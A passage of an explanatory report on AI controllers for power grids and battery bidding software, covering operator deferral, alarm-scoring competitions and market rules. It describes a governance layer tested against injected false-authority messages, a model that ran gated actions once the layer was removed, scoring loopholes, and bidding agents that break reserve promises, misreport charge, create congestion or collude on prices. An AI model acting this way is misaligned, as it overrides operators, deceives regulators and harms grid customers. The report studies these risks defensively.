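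When the operator has slightly too little time to decide, a small reversible action can provide the extra minutes. Suppose the direct line in the triangle grid is out of service and the flow through C is 77 megawatts, rising by 1 megawatt a minute towards the limit of 80. The flow will reach the limit in three minutes, which is too soon for the operator to decide. Moving 5 megawatts of production from A to B adds five minutes and costs about $17 over that time, if the plant at B can respond quickly enough.

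### The "with trust" competition

The demand on an operator's attention is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition with 100 participants that included this demand in the score. Several of the organisers worked for RTE, France's transmission grid operator.

Each agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. If any customers lost supply, that week ended in failure.

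At any step, the agent could raise an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Nobody received these alarms; the organisers represented the operator with an "attention budget" of at most three alarms. Each alarm reduced the budget by one, and the budget refilled at 1.5 alarms a day, so an agent needed 16 hours to regain one.

An alarm counted if it came more than 10 minutes and less than an hour before the grid failed. The organisers considered anything later useless to an operator who had to run a study first, and anything earlier too vague. For a failed week, the alarm score was:

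100 × [1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²] × a

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and a is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, but all nine positive scores reported for failed weeks fit the squared version.) A week without a failure scored 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

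An agent could therefore earn full alarm points for a collapse it had announced 35 minutes ahead. The scoring could have led an agent to raise an alarm and then let the grid fail at the announced time, but Marot and colleagues found no sign of this in the failed weeks they examined.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures preceded by a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
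| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time unable to afford an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Overall score | 57.5 | 47.6 |

The winning agent used a neural network to search up to four actions ahead, then simulated the best sequences. It raised an alarm only if no sequence cleared the overload, which is a sensible time to ask for help. The runner-up raised alarms more readily in response to overloads and used up its alarm budget sooner. In one week it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed and had none left to send closer to the failure.

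Neither agent was good at locating the problem. Judging by the reported scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, whereas random guessing among three areas would have got about three right. An operator who trusted the alarm would usually have looked in the wrong area first.

The timing results depend heavily on how quickly the operator is assumed to respond. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent sent an alarm, but only 10 minutes before the collapse. An operator who needed four minutes before acting would have had six left, and by that standard 15 of the 16 failures had an alarm in time. If the operator needed half an hour for a study, three of the nine valid alarms would also have been too late, and the other six would have left only 5 to 15 minutes to act. A utility that wants to use such a test therefore has to measure its own operators' response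 times first. Even then, the test can't show whether a person would have saved the grid, because the simulation had no operator who could intervene.

Marot and colleagues also tested a fixed alarm rule in a smaller experiment. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They applied it to two agents, each run through 24 simulated months, and neither agent completed any of them. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 months for an agent that did nothing and in 10 for one that simulated its actions and corrected many problems itself. Adding simulated outages to the rule raised the figures to 21 and 13. The more capable agent was harder to predict because it cleared many of the overloads that would have made the passive one fail, so the rule used alarms on overloads that didn't need human help. A utility that upgrades its controller should expect to retune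 the alarms too, even if the grid hasn't changed.

### What followed the competition

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna and Hassouna (2024) sorted agents' failures on simulated grids into five common types. Their best model predicted failures with 82% accuracy and the simpler outcome of whether the grid would survive with 87% accuracy. But accuracy counts false alarms and missed failures equally. In the example of the overloaded line, asking an operator unnecessarily costs a few hundred dollars and a wrong action costs $500,000, so a utility should accept many more false alarms than missed failures.

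*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), by the competition's organisers, outlined an assistant for operators and proposed testing complete versions in the competition's simulator. AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, has taken up the idea. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and the grid operator TenneT. In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their controller on a benchmark named after the project.

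*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes the project's software for power grids, which combines learned agents with a screen that shows operators the agents' suggestions. One of its alarms predicts when an agent is about to fail. Bessa planned to have the parts working together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the software is now available to anyone, and in one of its two use cases it alerts the operator when limits in the data prevent full autonomy.

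Evidence on how operators respond is still missing. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from trials with operators. The project's protocols could be used to measure how much attention people have, which the 2021 contest had assumed.

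### Making the controller ask

A deferral rule is useful only if the controller can't skip it. Mylonas and colleagues put the rule outside the model, in a governance layer between a language-model agent and a network twin of the Greek transmission grid. The agent can only propose an action, and the layer enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- Each request has a fixed maximum number of steps, five by default.
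- Any tool with side effects waits for an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from the grid software, never from the model's own text.

The layer was tested on 118 tasks, each run three times with each of four models of 12 to 35 billion parameters. Some tasks included attacks, such as a message falsely claiming authority to approve an action. Such claims have no effect, because the operator has to approve actions through a separate prompt on the dashboard. The rules held in all 1,416 runs, although the rule on numbers applied only to the 796 runs that ended in an answer. The models succeeded at 90% to 94% of the tasks, so a better model would succeed at more of them without changing what the layer allows.

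After the researchers removed the layer, the smallest model carried out 45 gated actions without approval. This doesn't show that it was trying to evade supervision, because only the layer could issue approval requests, and without it the model had no formal way to ask for approval and wait for it.

The gated actions were also milder than dispatch: simulating a line outage and starting two kinds of forecast. A test program gave the approvals in place of a human operator. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the layer always requests approval, but it did not test how well a person would judge the requests. In a longer series of runs with the smallest model, 3 of 60 proposals named one line when the task specified two. The layer correctly held them for approval, but only a person who compared the proposal with the original request would have caught the mistake.

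Some errors would be harder to notice. In 11 of 310 analysis runs, the model chose the wrong tool or settings and retrieved, for example, the grid state for the neighbouring hour or a forecast of generation instead of demand. Each number was real and correctly labelled, but it was not the one needed. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study to test whether operators catch such errors.

Each approval request works once, for one specific action, and expires after five minutes by default. Expiry is useful because an action that was safe at 3:00 may be unsafe at 3:20. But the operator of the overloaded line had nine minutes to answer, so with a five-minute expiry, a valid answer in the last four minutes would count as a missed deadline. On a real grid, the request's lifetime should match the time the controller has calculated for that decision, and the safety filter should check the action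 again just before it runs.

### Whether the final say catches mistakes

In a 2024 white paper, NERC said that operators should have the final input on actions generated by AI. This fits the deferral rule well for decisions that take minutes. When a frequency fall lasts a second, people can only approve the settings beforehand. The harder problem is that an operator with the final say can still approve almost everything the AI proposes.

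The value of asking depends on how many of the controller's mistakes the operator catches. If the operator catches a share r of them and wrongly overrules a share v of its correct proposals, then:

p_o = p_c × (1 − r) + (1 − p_c) × v

With p_c = 2%, r = 60% and v = 0.2%, p_o is about 1%, as in the example of the overloaded line. If r drops to 10%, p_o rises to 2%, and the expected loss from asking becomes $11,000, compared with $10,000 if the controller acts alone. With these numbers, the operator has to catch at least a fifth of the controller's mistakes for asking to reduce the expected loss.

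Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, lowers r directly. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that decision support can produce over-reliance and weaker judgment even when a person keeps formal authority. It focuses on decision-makers such as judges, physicians and caseworkers. Grid operators have some advantages over them, since they train on simulators and often see the result of an action within minutes. But they may also have less time to think, so there's no good reason to assume they are immune.

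Too many alarms make R longer, and a controller is most likely to ask for help when alarms are frequent. *Building smarter grids with AI*, a presentation on European projects, reports up to 200 alarm messages a minute in data from E-REDES, a Portuguese distribution company, and estimates that only about 10% of its 8.6 million historical records were relevant. Even if a filter removed the other 90%, a burst of 200 would leave 20 a minute, or one every three seconds. An operator who normally answers in four minutes may take far longer during such a burst, so the controller should estimate R from the operator's current workload instead of using a fixed figure.

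Operators may also lose the skill they need to judge a proposal. If a controller handles 198 of the 200 overloads an operator used to deal with each year, the operator practices on only two, probably the hardest. Marot and colleagues describe a related "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people who have stopped following the grid closely have to step in without knowing what or where the problem is. This concern is plausible, but they give no control-room measurements of it, and their contest had no human operators.

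All of this is a reason to measure r and to design the request so that r stays high, rather than a good argument for removing the operator. A utility can mix faulty proposals into simulator sessions and count how many the operators reject. It needs a fair number of them, because if operators catch 10 of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 41%, which is too wide a range to show whether r reaches the one-fifth needed in the example. Where there is time, operators can also choose an action before they see the controller's proposal, which gives them practice and makes it harder to agree out of habit. Regular shifts without the controller would also help with skill.

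A request should also be easy to reject. Showing only one proposal and an approve button encourages operators to agree. Besides the contents of a flag, the request should show at least one alternative that has passed the safety filter, and what will happen if nobody acts. The controller should send few requests, because each unnecessary one makes the operator more likely to approve the next without thinking.

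### When the operator's instruction would breach a limit

Deference also has limits, because an operator can give an unsafe instruction. Grid rules already deal with this between organisations. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6), which took effect on April 1, 2024, requires plant operators and local utilities, among others, to follow operating instructions from the organisation running the transmission grid or balancing supply and demand. They may decline only if the instruction is physically impossible or would violate "safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". They must then tell whoever issued it that they can't comply, and be able to produce the requirement that justified declining. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists no replacement for this standard among those due to take effect after August 27, 2026.

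The standard binds organisations and gives no rights or duties to software. But an AI that carries out instructions should have the same ground for declining, because here too the person issuing an instruction can't see every limit on the equipment that will carry it out. If a transmission operator tells a plant to raise its output beyond what a damaged transformer can handle, the plant should decline whether a person or a program receives the call.

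The controller's grounds for refusing an instruction should be as narrow as those on NERC's list, which doesn't include lost revenue or a belief that another plan would be better. An instruction to cut off customers harms them, and a controller trained to keep customers supplied would score it badly. But the controller has no ground to refuse if the purpose is to bring the grid back within a limit that guards against cascading outages. To refuse an instruction, it should be able to name the specific written limit that the instruction would breach, just as a plant owner has to produce the requirement behind a refusal.

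Suppose the direct line in the triangle is out, the sale is at 80 megawatts, and the operator tells the controller to raise it to 90. The controller should wait to carry out the instruction and reply at once that the increase would put the lines through C 10 megawatts over their emergency rating, but that the plant at B could supply the extra 10. The operator may know that the utility corrected the rating that morning, in which case the controller should use the new rating once it is verified. If the two still have different ratings, the lower one should apply until someone finds out which is right. NERC sets the same rule for transmission operators when their operating limits differ.

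If the operator insists, the controller can keep refusing to carry out the step itself, but it shouldn't lock the manual controls, reverse what the operator does, or counteract it in some other way. It should pass the objection to a shift supervisor and keep showing the predicted overload. Quietly complying in part is worse than openly refusing, because a controller that is told to cut output by 10 megawatts and cuts it by 5 without saying so leaves the operator with a false picture of the grid.

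When the AI thinks an instruction is unsafe, it should object but let the operator decide, because unsafe instructions are rare and most of its objections will probably be wrong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 instructions would breach a real limit, and the AI catches it but also objects to 1% of the sound ones because of faulty records. It then raises about 101 objections, of which 100 are mistaken. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the total is under an hour. If the AI could overrule the operator, it would block 100 sound instructions, some of which might be urgent, to stop one unsafe one. The drawback of leaving the decision to the operator is that a tired operator may dismiss the one objection that was right.

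Where breaching a safety margin could kill someone or destroy equipment, a firm veto can still be worth having, even if it sometimes blocks safe actions. The veto belongs in simple devices, such as protection relays and the physical locks that keep a line dead while a crew works on it. Engineers can test these devices far more thoroughly than a learned controller, and the devices constrain both the AI and the operator.

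The hardest case is an instruction to wait. In the example of the line with the 15-minute rating, the operator might tell the controller at minute 8 to hold off. The controller had permission to start the fallback at minute 9 only if nobody answered, so it shouldn't start it against the instruction. It should reply that waiting past minute 9 will take the line beyond its rating, keep the fallback ready to start with one command, and alert the supervisor. The operator may have a crew near the line or another correction under way that doesn't appear in the controller's data, and if the operator is wrong, the line's own protection remains the last defence.

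## When storage bidding software should decline a profitable offer

Battery bidding software can submit offers all day without anyone reading them, so an operator rarely has the chance to stop a bad one. It also works for the battery's owner, who may gain most by selling energy that the grid operator has already paid them to hold. The software therefore has to decline some profitable offers by itself.

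A battery earns money in two main ways. One is to buy energy when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The profit on each megawatt-hour sold is:

p_sell − p_buy / η − w

Here η is the share of purchased energy the battery can give back, and w is the cost of wear. If the battery buys at $20 and sells at $60, with an η of 85% and $5 of wear, the profit is about $31.

The other way is to sell reserve, which earns money whether or not the grid operator calls on it. In an example from its training slides, ERCOT (2026) pays $77 per megawatt for 55 megawatts over one hour, or $4,235. Such payments have become less dependable as more batteries compete for them. An analyst quoted in pv magazine's *Battery energy storage revenues for ancillary services fall nearly 90% in ERCOT* (2025) blamed the fall on saturation and urged owners to look beyond reserve. That leaves owners more dependent on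 spikes in the energy price.

### The energy a battery has already promised

Before it offers energy for sale, the software should check that enough will remain for every reserve promise:

E − E_min ≥ Σ Rₖ × dₖ

E is the state of charge after the sale, and E_min is the lowest level the battery can safely reach. Rₖ is the megawatts promised for reserve k, and dₖ is the number of hours the battery must be able to sustain them. The battery also needs enough power to deliver the sale and the reserve at the same time. If it can discharge at 60 megawatts and has promised 50 as reserve, it can sell only 10, however much energy it holds.

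Suppose a 200 MWh battery holds 130 MWh and has sold 50 MW of reserve for two hours. Ignoring losses and taking E_min as zero, it has to keep 50 × 2 = 100 MWh and can sell the other 30 MWh. If the energy price jumps to $5,000 per MWh, the software should sell the 30 MWh for $150,000. It should decline to sell the remaining 100 MWh, which would earn $500,000 but leave nothing for the reserve.

The battery has to keep less energy in reserve as time passes. If an hour passes and the grid operator hasn't called on the reserve, 50 MWh covers the remaining hour and the software can sell another 50. The price may have fallen by then, so a program that maximises profit would tend to sell early.

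The check also needs a margin for error, because software estimates a battery's charge instead of measuring it. If the estimate could be 5 MWh too high, only 25 MWh is safe to sell. Some kinds of reserve absorb power instead of supplying it, so the battery has to keep empty space for them. If a group of data centres drops off the grid, a full battery can't absorb the surplus power.

### When breaking the promise pays

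Texas now settles reserve in two steps. According to Yes Energy's *ERCOT RTC+B Market Changes*, a reserve sale made a day ahead is binding only financially. The owner receives the day-ahead price, and if the battery provides less reserve on the day, the owner pays the real-time reserve price for the shortfall. In the example, the extra profit from selling the reserved energy is:

100 × $5,000 − 100 × r − π × F

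The first 100 is the energy sold, in megawatt-hours. The second is the missing reserve, 50 megawatts for two hours. r is the real-time reserve price, and π is the probability that the regulator imposes a penalty F. Software that only maximises profit breaks the promise whenever the result is positive.

For F, the maximum penalty in Texas is $25,000 per violation per day, according to a settlement that Hodnett (2025) filed with Pennsylvania's regulator in *Updates for Tenaska Power Management, LLC (TPM) Application*. The settlement also cites a Texas rule that energy and reserve offers must come from equipment that is available and able to perform, so the offer would be a violation even if nobody called on the reserve.

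| What the owner loses by breaking the promise | Loss | Left from the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve payment, at $77 | $7,700 | $492,300 |
| One maximum penalty | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| Replacement reserve at $4,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Replacement reserve at $4,900 | $490,000 | $10,000 |
| Replacement reserve at $4,900 and one maximum penalty | $515,000 | −$15,000 |

The replacement cost is by far the strongest deterrent. Because the market computes energy and reserve prices together, the two tend to rise together in a shortage. If the plant supplying the last megawatt of reserve can produce energy for $100, it gives up $4,900 by holding back, so the reserve price should be about $4,900. Even then, the software would gain $10,000 by breaking the promise, and it would do so if it estimated the chance of a penalty at below 40%. If the regulator counted each of the 24 five-minute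 intervals as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $600,000.

Regulators can also take back the gain. If they do so each time they catch a breach, and add a penalty F to a gain G, breaking the promise still pays whenever:

π < G / (G + F)

If being caught means returning a $500,000 gain and paying a $25,000 penalty, a violation is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 95%. Past settlements suggest similar thresholds. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Settlement Agreement Relating to Tenaska Power Services Co.'s Alleged Violations* (2025) took back $28.2 million and added a penalty of $353,500, which gives a threshold of 99%. FERC (2024) took back $381,724 from companies that sold reserve in California and added a penalty of $105,000, which gives a threshold of 78%. The terms of the FERC settlement don't mention AI.

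These firms cooperated, and a deliberate breach would probably cost more. Most of Tenaska's excess revenue came from wrong data about how much its clients' plants could produce during the winter storm of February 2021, and Tenaska had tried to return it before any enforcement began. The order describes no role for AI or batteries. But a program that treats a penalty as an ordinary cost will sometimes break the rule because doing so is more profitable, just as dispatch software accepts an overload when relieving it costs more than the penalty price. The software should therefore never be allowed to make an offer that fails the feasibility condition.

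### A settings change at Hornsdale

A battery can hold plenty of energy and still fail to deliver the power it has offered. The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia, sold a service for stabilising grid frequency after a sudden disturbance. CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a barristers' case note, reports that Hornsdale offered to provide 41 megawatts if frequency fell from 50 to 49.5 hertz. On July 23, 2019, Tesla, which helped operate the battery, installed a firmware update that changed a setting called droop from the agreed 1.7% to 3.7%.

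Droop is the percentage change in frequency that would move a plant through its full output, so a higher value means a weaker response:

response = P × (Δf − b) / (f₀ × droop)

P is the battery's power, Δf the change in frequency, f₀ the normal frequency, and b a small band in which the battery doesn't react. A band of 0.15 hertz reproduces Hornsdale's offer, since 100 × 0.35 / (50 × 0.017) is 41 megawatts. Raising the droop from 1.7% to 3.7% reduces the result to about 19 megawatts.

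On October 9, a power station in Queensland stopped unexpectedly, and Hornsdale supplied less than it had offered. Tesla corrected the setting on November 14. By then Hornsdale had failed to comply with 185,738 dispatch instructions, a number that is high partly because the grid operator issues them every five minutes.

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) took the case to court, and Hornsdale admitted that it couldn't have provided the services it was paid for. On June 28, 2022, the Federal Court found that Hornsdale had breached three rules. The AER summarises the breaches as failures to match the battery's offers, its instructions and its registered technical characteristics. The court ordered Hornsdale to pay a A$900,000 penalty, which both sides had proposed, and to contribute to the regulator's legal costs. According to CommBar Matters, Hornsdale had received A$6.4 million for the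 service over the period and repaid A$3.4 million.

The breaches resulted from a configuration failure, not from an AI choosing profit. The judge accepted that they were inadvertent, though he also weighed Hornsdale's failure to monitor its performance properly. Hornsdale's owner blamed a defective firmware upgrade and noted that the regulator had found no actual loss or damage, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022).

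Bidding software could easily repeat the mistake, because a check on stored energy would have passed every one of those offers. The software also has to compare the response it sells with the response the battery delivers. It can do this during small frequency disturbances, which are common. If frequency moves 0.25 hertz, a battery with a droop of 1.7% should supply about 12 megawatts, and one with a droop of 3.7% about 5. A few such events would have revealed the change. After any firmware update, the software should stop selling the service until the battery passes a test.

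### Texas batteries that ran out of energy

On the evening of September 6, 2023, Texas had high demand, little wind and fading solar output. Woodfin and Ögelman (2023), in *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review*, report that using all available generation overloaded a critical transmission path out of South Texas. ERCOT cut generation there to relieve the path, which worsened the shortage elsewhere. By 7:25 p.m. frequency had fallen to 59.77 hertz, and ERCOT declared the second level of its energy emergency. Frequency-responsive reserve still appeared to exceed 2,000 megawatts, so either the equipment wasn't responding properly or its owners had misreported their reserve.

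Woodfin (2024), in *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186, Improvements Prior to the RTC+B Project*, later told ERCOT's board that several batteries with reserve duties had run out of energy. According to the American Public Power Association, ERCOT had already called on several kinds of reserve before the emergency, so some batteries may have run out by delivering the reserve their owners were paid to provide. The empty batteries therefore don't show that owners had sold the reserve for profit. None of these accounts reports a role for AI.

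ERCOT had proposed a rule that June, NPRR1186, that would have required a battery to hold enough energy for each reserve it provided. ERCOT would have reported certain failures to the body that monitors reliability. A second proposal, in November, would have taken back the reserve payment when a battery's charge was too low.

Battery owners argued that the rule would keep energy from the grid when it was most needed. Plus Power, Eolian and Jupiter Power, in comments published by ERCOT, gave the example of a battery providing 25 megawatts of non-spinning reserve, a slower type of reserve that had to last four hours. Under the rule, the battery would have to start the hour with 100 MWh, though it could deliver only 25 MWh of reserve during that hour. If it had promised nothing for the next hour, the other 75 MWh would go unused, even in a shortage. The owners also warned that a battery might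 have to stop discharging and recharge during an emergency to meet the requirement at the start of the next hour.

The owners stood to earn more under a looser rule, but both points were sound for a requirement that stayed fixed while the reserve was in use. The points were weaker for a battery that had promised reserve for several consecutive hours, since it would need most of the required charge if the emergency lasted. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state of charge rules an improvement but still impact availability*, ERCOT later cut the requirement to one hour of charge, but many owners still called it discriminatory because no other kind of plant had its fuel monitored this way.

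The Texas commission sided with them in January 2024 and had ERCOT remove the compliance requirement. Liebmann, Littlefield and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Landscape*, explain that owners could have faced enforcement for low charge even after their batteries delivered everything ERCOT asked for, and that commissioners feared owners would stop offering reserve. Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT state of charge rules for BESS* quotes one commissioner as saying that "every resource fails".

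The Tenaska order supports him on that. In January 2018, ERCOT ordered a gas plant to start because its owner had listed it as available, and learned 17 minutes later that the plant had no gas. But this is a better argument for checking fuel at gas plants than for ignoring charge in batteries. After the decision, ERCOT planned to count a battery's available megawatts as reserve, however briefly the battery could sustain them. A battery with 5 MWh left could count as 50 megawatts of reserve, although at that output it would be empty in six minutes. Profit-maximising software would have had little reason under that test to keep more charge.

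### How the redesigned Texas market checks charge

On December 5, 2025, ERCOT introduced RTC+B ("real-time co-optimization plus batteries"), a market system that uses a conventional optimiser. Previously, ERCOT fixed reserve a day ahead and then dispatched energy around it. Now the software determines every five minutes whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*).

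The software also checks a battery's charge before it awards anything. *Real-Time Co-Optimization + Batteries* (Ragsdale, 2025) states that the battery must have enough energy to sustain each award for a set time, and that the software won't take the battery outside the minimum and maximum charge its owner reports. The table applies those times to the 130 MWh battery.

| Type of reserve | Required duration | Energy needed for 50 megawatts | Left to sell |
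|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and responsive reserve | 30 minutes | 25 MWh | 105 MWh |
| Contingency reserve | 1 hour | 50 MWh | 80 MWh |
| Non-spinning reserve | 4 hours | 200 MWh | None; 130 MWh supports only 32.5 megawatts |

ERCOT's check for contingency reserve would let the battery sell 80 MWh, whereas a promise covering two hours left only 30 MWh to sell. The check covers only the next hour and then repeats, so a battery that sold 80 MWh would pass it now but have nothing for the second hour if ERCOT used the reserve throughout the first. The owner would then have to pay for the missing reserve. To honor the two-hour promise, the software should keep the full 100 MWh unless ERCOT itself moves the reserve to another plant.

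RTC+B resolves much of the owners' complaint about idle energy, because ERCOT can release a battery from reserve within five minutes when energy is worth more. It also rightly leaves that decision to ERCOT, which can compare every plant. At $5,000 per megawatt-hour, customers may need the energy now more than they need protection against a later failure, but the battery's software has too little information about the grid to judge that. Yes Energy's *6 Months in Review* explains that ERCOT's new demand curves use up non-spinning reserve first and then contingency reserve, so that the more specialised kinds last longest.

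The four-hour requirement is still disputed. ERCOT's *Ancillary Service Duration under Real-Time Co-Optimization* (2025) defends it by citing May 13, 2022 and March 2, 2025, when ERCOT used non-spinning reserve for more than four hours. Jupiter Power objected that a battery would have to hold 48 times the energy that a five-minute award needs, and might have no room to absorb power if a large customer disconnected.

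The independent market monitor wanted the requirement capped at one hour. In comments published by ERCOT, it argued that a longer requirement raises reserve prices, which gives gas plants a reason to hold back as reserve while batteries use up their limited energy. In a shortage, it would be safer to run the gas plants and hold the batteries in reserve. The monitor's argument is strong when gas plants are available to run, but on an evening when every plant is already running, one-hour batteries can't replace four hours of reserve. The commission approved ERCOT's version in July 2025, and Drake lists the durations among the issues that ERCOT plans to revisit. ERCOT is developing another reserve product as an addition to the new market, according to its *PUCT Report* (2026).

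Early results fit the view that the rule shifts batteries towards shorter reserves. Drake reports that batteries' share of contingency reserve has grown, while their share of non-spinning reserve has fallen a little. Spector found in *Texas' energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* that the day-ahead price of non-spinning reserve reached nearly $78 on the first day, compared with $25 on a similar day that week. Eolian had stopped offering day-ahead reserve from its batteries that sell directly into the market. The high prices didn't return in the following days, so they may have reflected nervousness about a new system.

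The day-ahead market ignores a battery's charge, so an owner can sell more than the battery can deliver. A battery with 130 MWh of charge that sold 50 megawatts of non-spinning reserve a day ahead could provide at most 32.5 megawatts in real time. At a day-ahead price of $78 per megawatt, the other 17.5 megawatts would bring in $1,365 an hour, but replacing them would cost $17,500 an hour if the real-time price rose to $1,000. Bidding software trained on a year of calm prices could learn to oversell every day.

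The second gap is in the data the battery reports. Suppose the battery holds 130 MWh but reports 200. ERCOT's software could let it sell 100 MWh and still count 100 MWh as reserve, when only 30 remained. The owner would owe nothing for the missing reserve, because ERCOT would not see the shortfall until it called on that reserve. The Tenaska case shows how much money wrong data can bring in, even by accident. Software that trades for the battery's profit should therefore not be able to edit the charge level reported to ERCOT.

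### Profiting from scarcity or congestion

An offer can be feasible and still harm the grid. An owner with several batteries can raise the price by holding some of them back. Suppose a 100-megawatt fleet would earn $200 per megawatt-hour by offering its full capacity, but offering only 60 megawatts would raise the price to $900. Holding back raises the hour's revenue from $20,000 to $54,000 and leaves 40 megawatt-hours to sell later. The grid loses 40 megawatts during a shortage, and the grid operator may have to replace them from reserve.

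It is often reasonable to delay selling a battery's energy. A battery that sells its last megawatt-hour at 6:00 has nothing to sell at 8:00. Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that the price at 8:00 will be $5,000 and otherwise expects $300. The energy is then worth 0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 300 = $1,240. Offering to sell it for $1,240 at 6:00 is reasonable, because waiting saves the energy for the hour when the grid is likely to need it most.

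Woodfin and Ögelman noted that batteries on the short side of the overloaded path in Texas generally had high offer prices in September 2023. More output from these batteries would have relieved the path. Their owners may have been holding back to raise the price or saving energy for a worse hour, and the offers alone aren't enough to tell which.

A useful test is to estimate what price the software would offer if its sales couldn't change the market price. In the example, a small battery's offer would be $1,240. If a large fleet in the same position offers at $4,000, the extra $2,760 probably comes from its power over the price. The test can fail if the software inflates its forecasts, so someone should compare them with actual prices. If a program predicts a 20% chance of $5,000 every evening, the price should reach that level on about one evening in five.

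Creating congestion is harder to excuse. In the triangle grid, the N-1 rule limits customers at B to 80 megawatts from A. If they need exactly 80, energy costs $20 everywhere. Suppose the owner of a battery at B also holds a financial contract that pays the price difference between A and B on 80 megawatts. If the battery charges at 5 megawatts, demand at B rises to 85, the expensive plant there has to run, and the price at B rises to $60. Charging then costs the owner $300 an hour instead of $100, but the contract pays 80 × $40 = $3,200. The owner gains a net $3,000 an hour by deliberately pushing demand at B past the N-1 limit.

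A learning controller could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its reward included the contract. The designers can prevent most such cases by rewarding the controller only for the battery's own profit and keeping the contract positions out of its data. Charging at $60 when it could have charged at $20 an hour earlier would then count as a mistake. A separate monitor should look for trades that lose money on their own but make money for another part of the company.

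### Bidders that learn to keep prices high

Several owners can also hold prices up together without agreeing to. Suppose two owners each earn $10,000 a day when both ask for high prices. One that undercuts the other earns $18,000 that day, but the other responds, and both then earn $4,000 a day. If each values tomorrow's income at δ times today's, staying high pays when:

10,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 18,000 + 4,000 × δ / (1 − δ)

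This holds when δ is at least 0.57. For owners who meet every day, δ is close to 1, so high prices can last as long as each expects the other to respond.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

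Abada and Lambin applied a similar method to battery operation in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). Their programs also reached outcomes that looked collusive, but the researchers traced this partly to the programs exploring too few alternatives, rather than to a clever strategy of punishment. Better exploration or a regulator's intervention during training could therefore bring prices down.

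Simple learning algorithms need many rounds of practice, which would be expensive on a live market, but language models may not need as many. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. An owner could therefore cause high prices with a harmless-looking sentence about protecting long-term profit.

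All three experiments used simulated markets with few competitors. Texas has more than 1,900 active market participants, which makes coordination across the whole state much less likely. The risk is greater behind a congested line, where only two or three batteries may be able to relieve the congestion. It is also greater when several owners use the same vendor, because one program that sees all their data could set their offers jointly without having to learn anything about rivals. Vendors should keep each client's data and training separate.

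### The EU's duties for trading algorithms

The EU has rules aimed directly at automated energy trading. Its regulation on energy market integrity, REMIT, dates from 2011, and Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026) gives April 11, 2024 as the date of the amending regulation. The new Article 5a requires companies that trade by algorithm to have effective controls. Nord Pool's *Market Surveillance Newsletter December 2024* (2024), from a European power exchange, lists what these must do:

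- keep trading systems resilient, with enough capacity and suitable limits
- prevent erroneous orders
- prevent trades that could create or contribute to a disorderly market
- ensure full testing and proper monitoring.

The company also needs a plan to keep operating if its trading system fails. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, it must notify both its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that it trades by algorithm. ACER's *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* covers how these notifications work. The duties also apply to software bought from a vendor, so a battery owner can't avoid them by outsourcing its bids.

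Regulators wrote these rules largely as a precaution. Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* notes that the known cases of erroneous orders all appeared to involve human traders, including a November 2023 case in Finland that authorities were still investigating. The rules apply whether or not the algorithm learns, which is sensible because a fixed program can submit a wrong offer just as quickly.

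For batteries, the requirement to prevent erroneous orders comes closest to the feasibility condition, because offering energy the battery doesn't have is an error whatever the cause. But the listed duties don't set how many hours of charge a reserve needs, so the grid operator's rules still have to. Tacit coordination is harder to fit under these duties, because two programs that each pass their tests alone may still keep prices high when they bid in the same market, and neither company can test the other's program.

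### What to refuse, reprice or report

| Situation | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The sale would use energy promised as reserve | Refuse that part and sell only what is free |
| A settings change may have altered the battery's response | Stop offering the affected reserve until the battery passes a test |
| The trade loses money by itself but benefits another contract | Refuse it and alert the company's compliance staff |
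| The energy is probably worth more later | Raise the price to its expected later value |
| The offer is far above what a small battery would ask | Lower it to that level, or have a person justify it |
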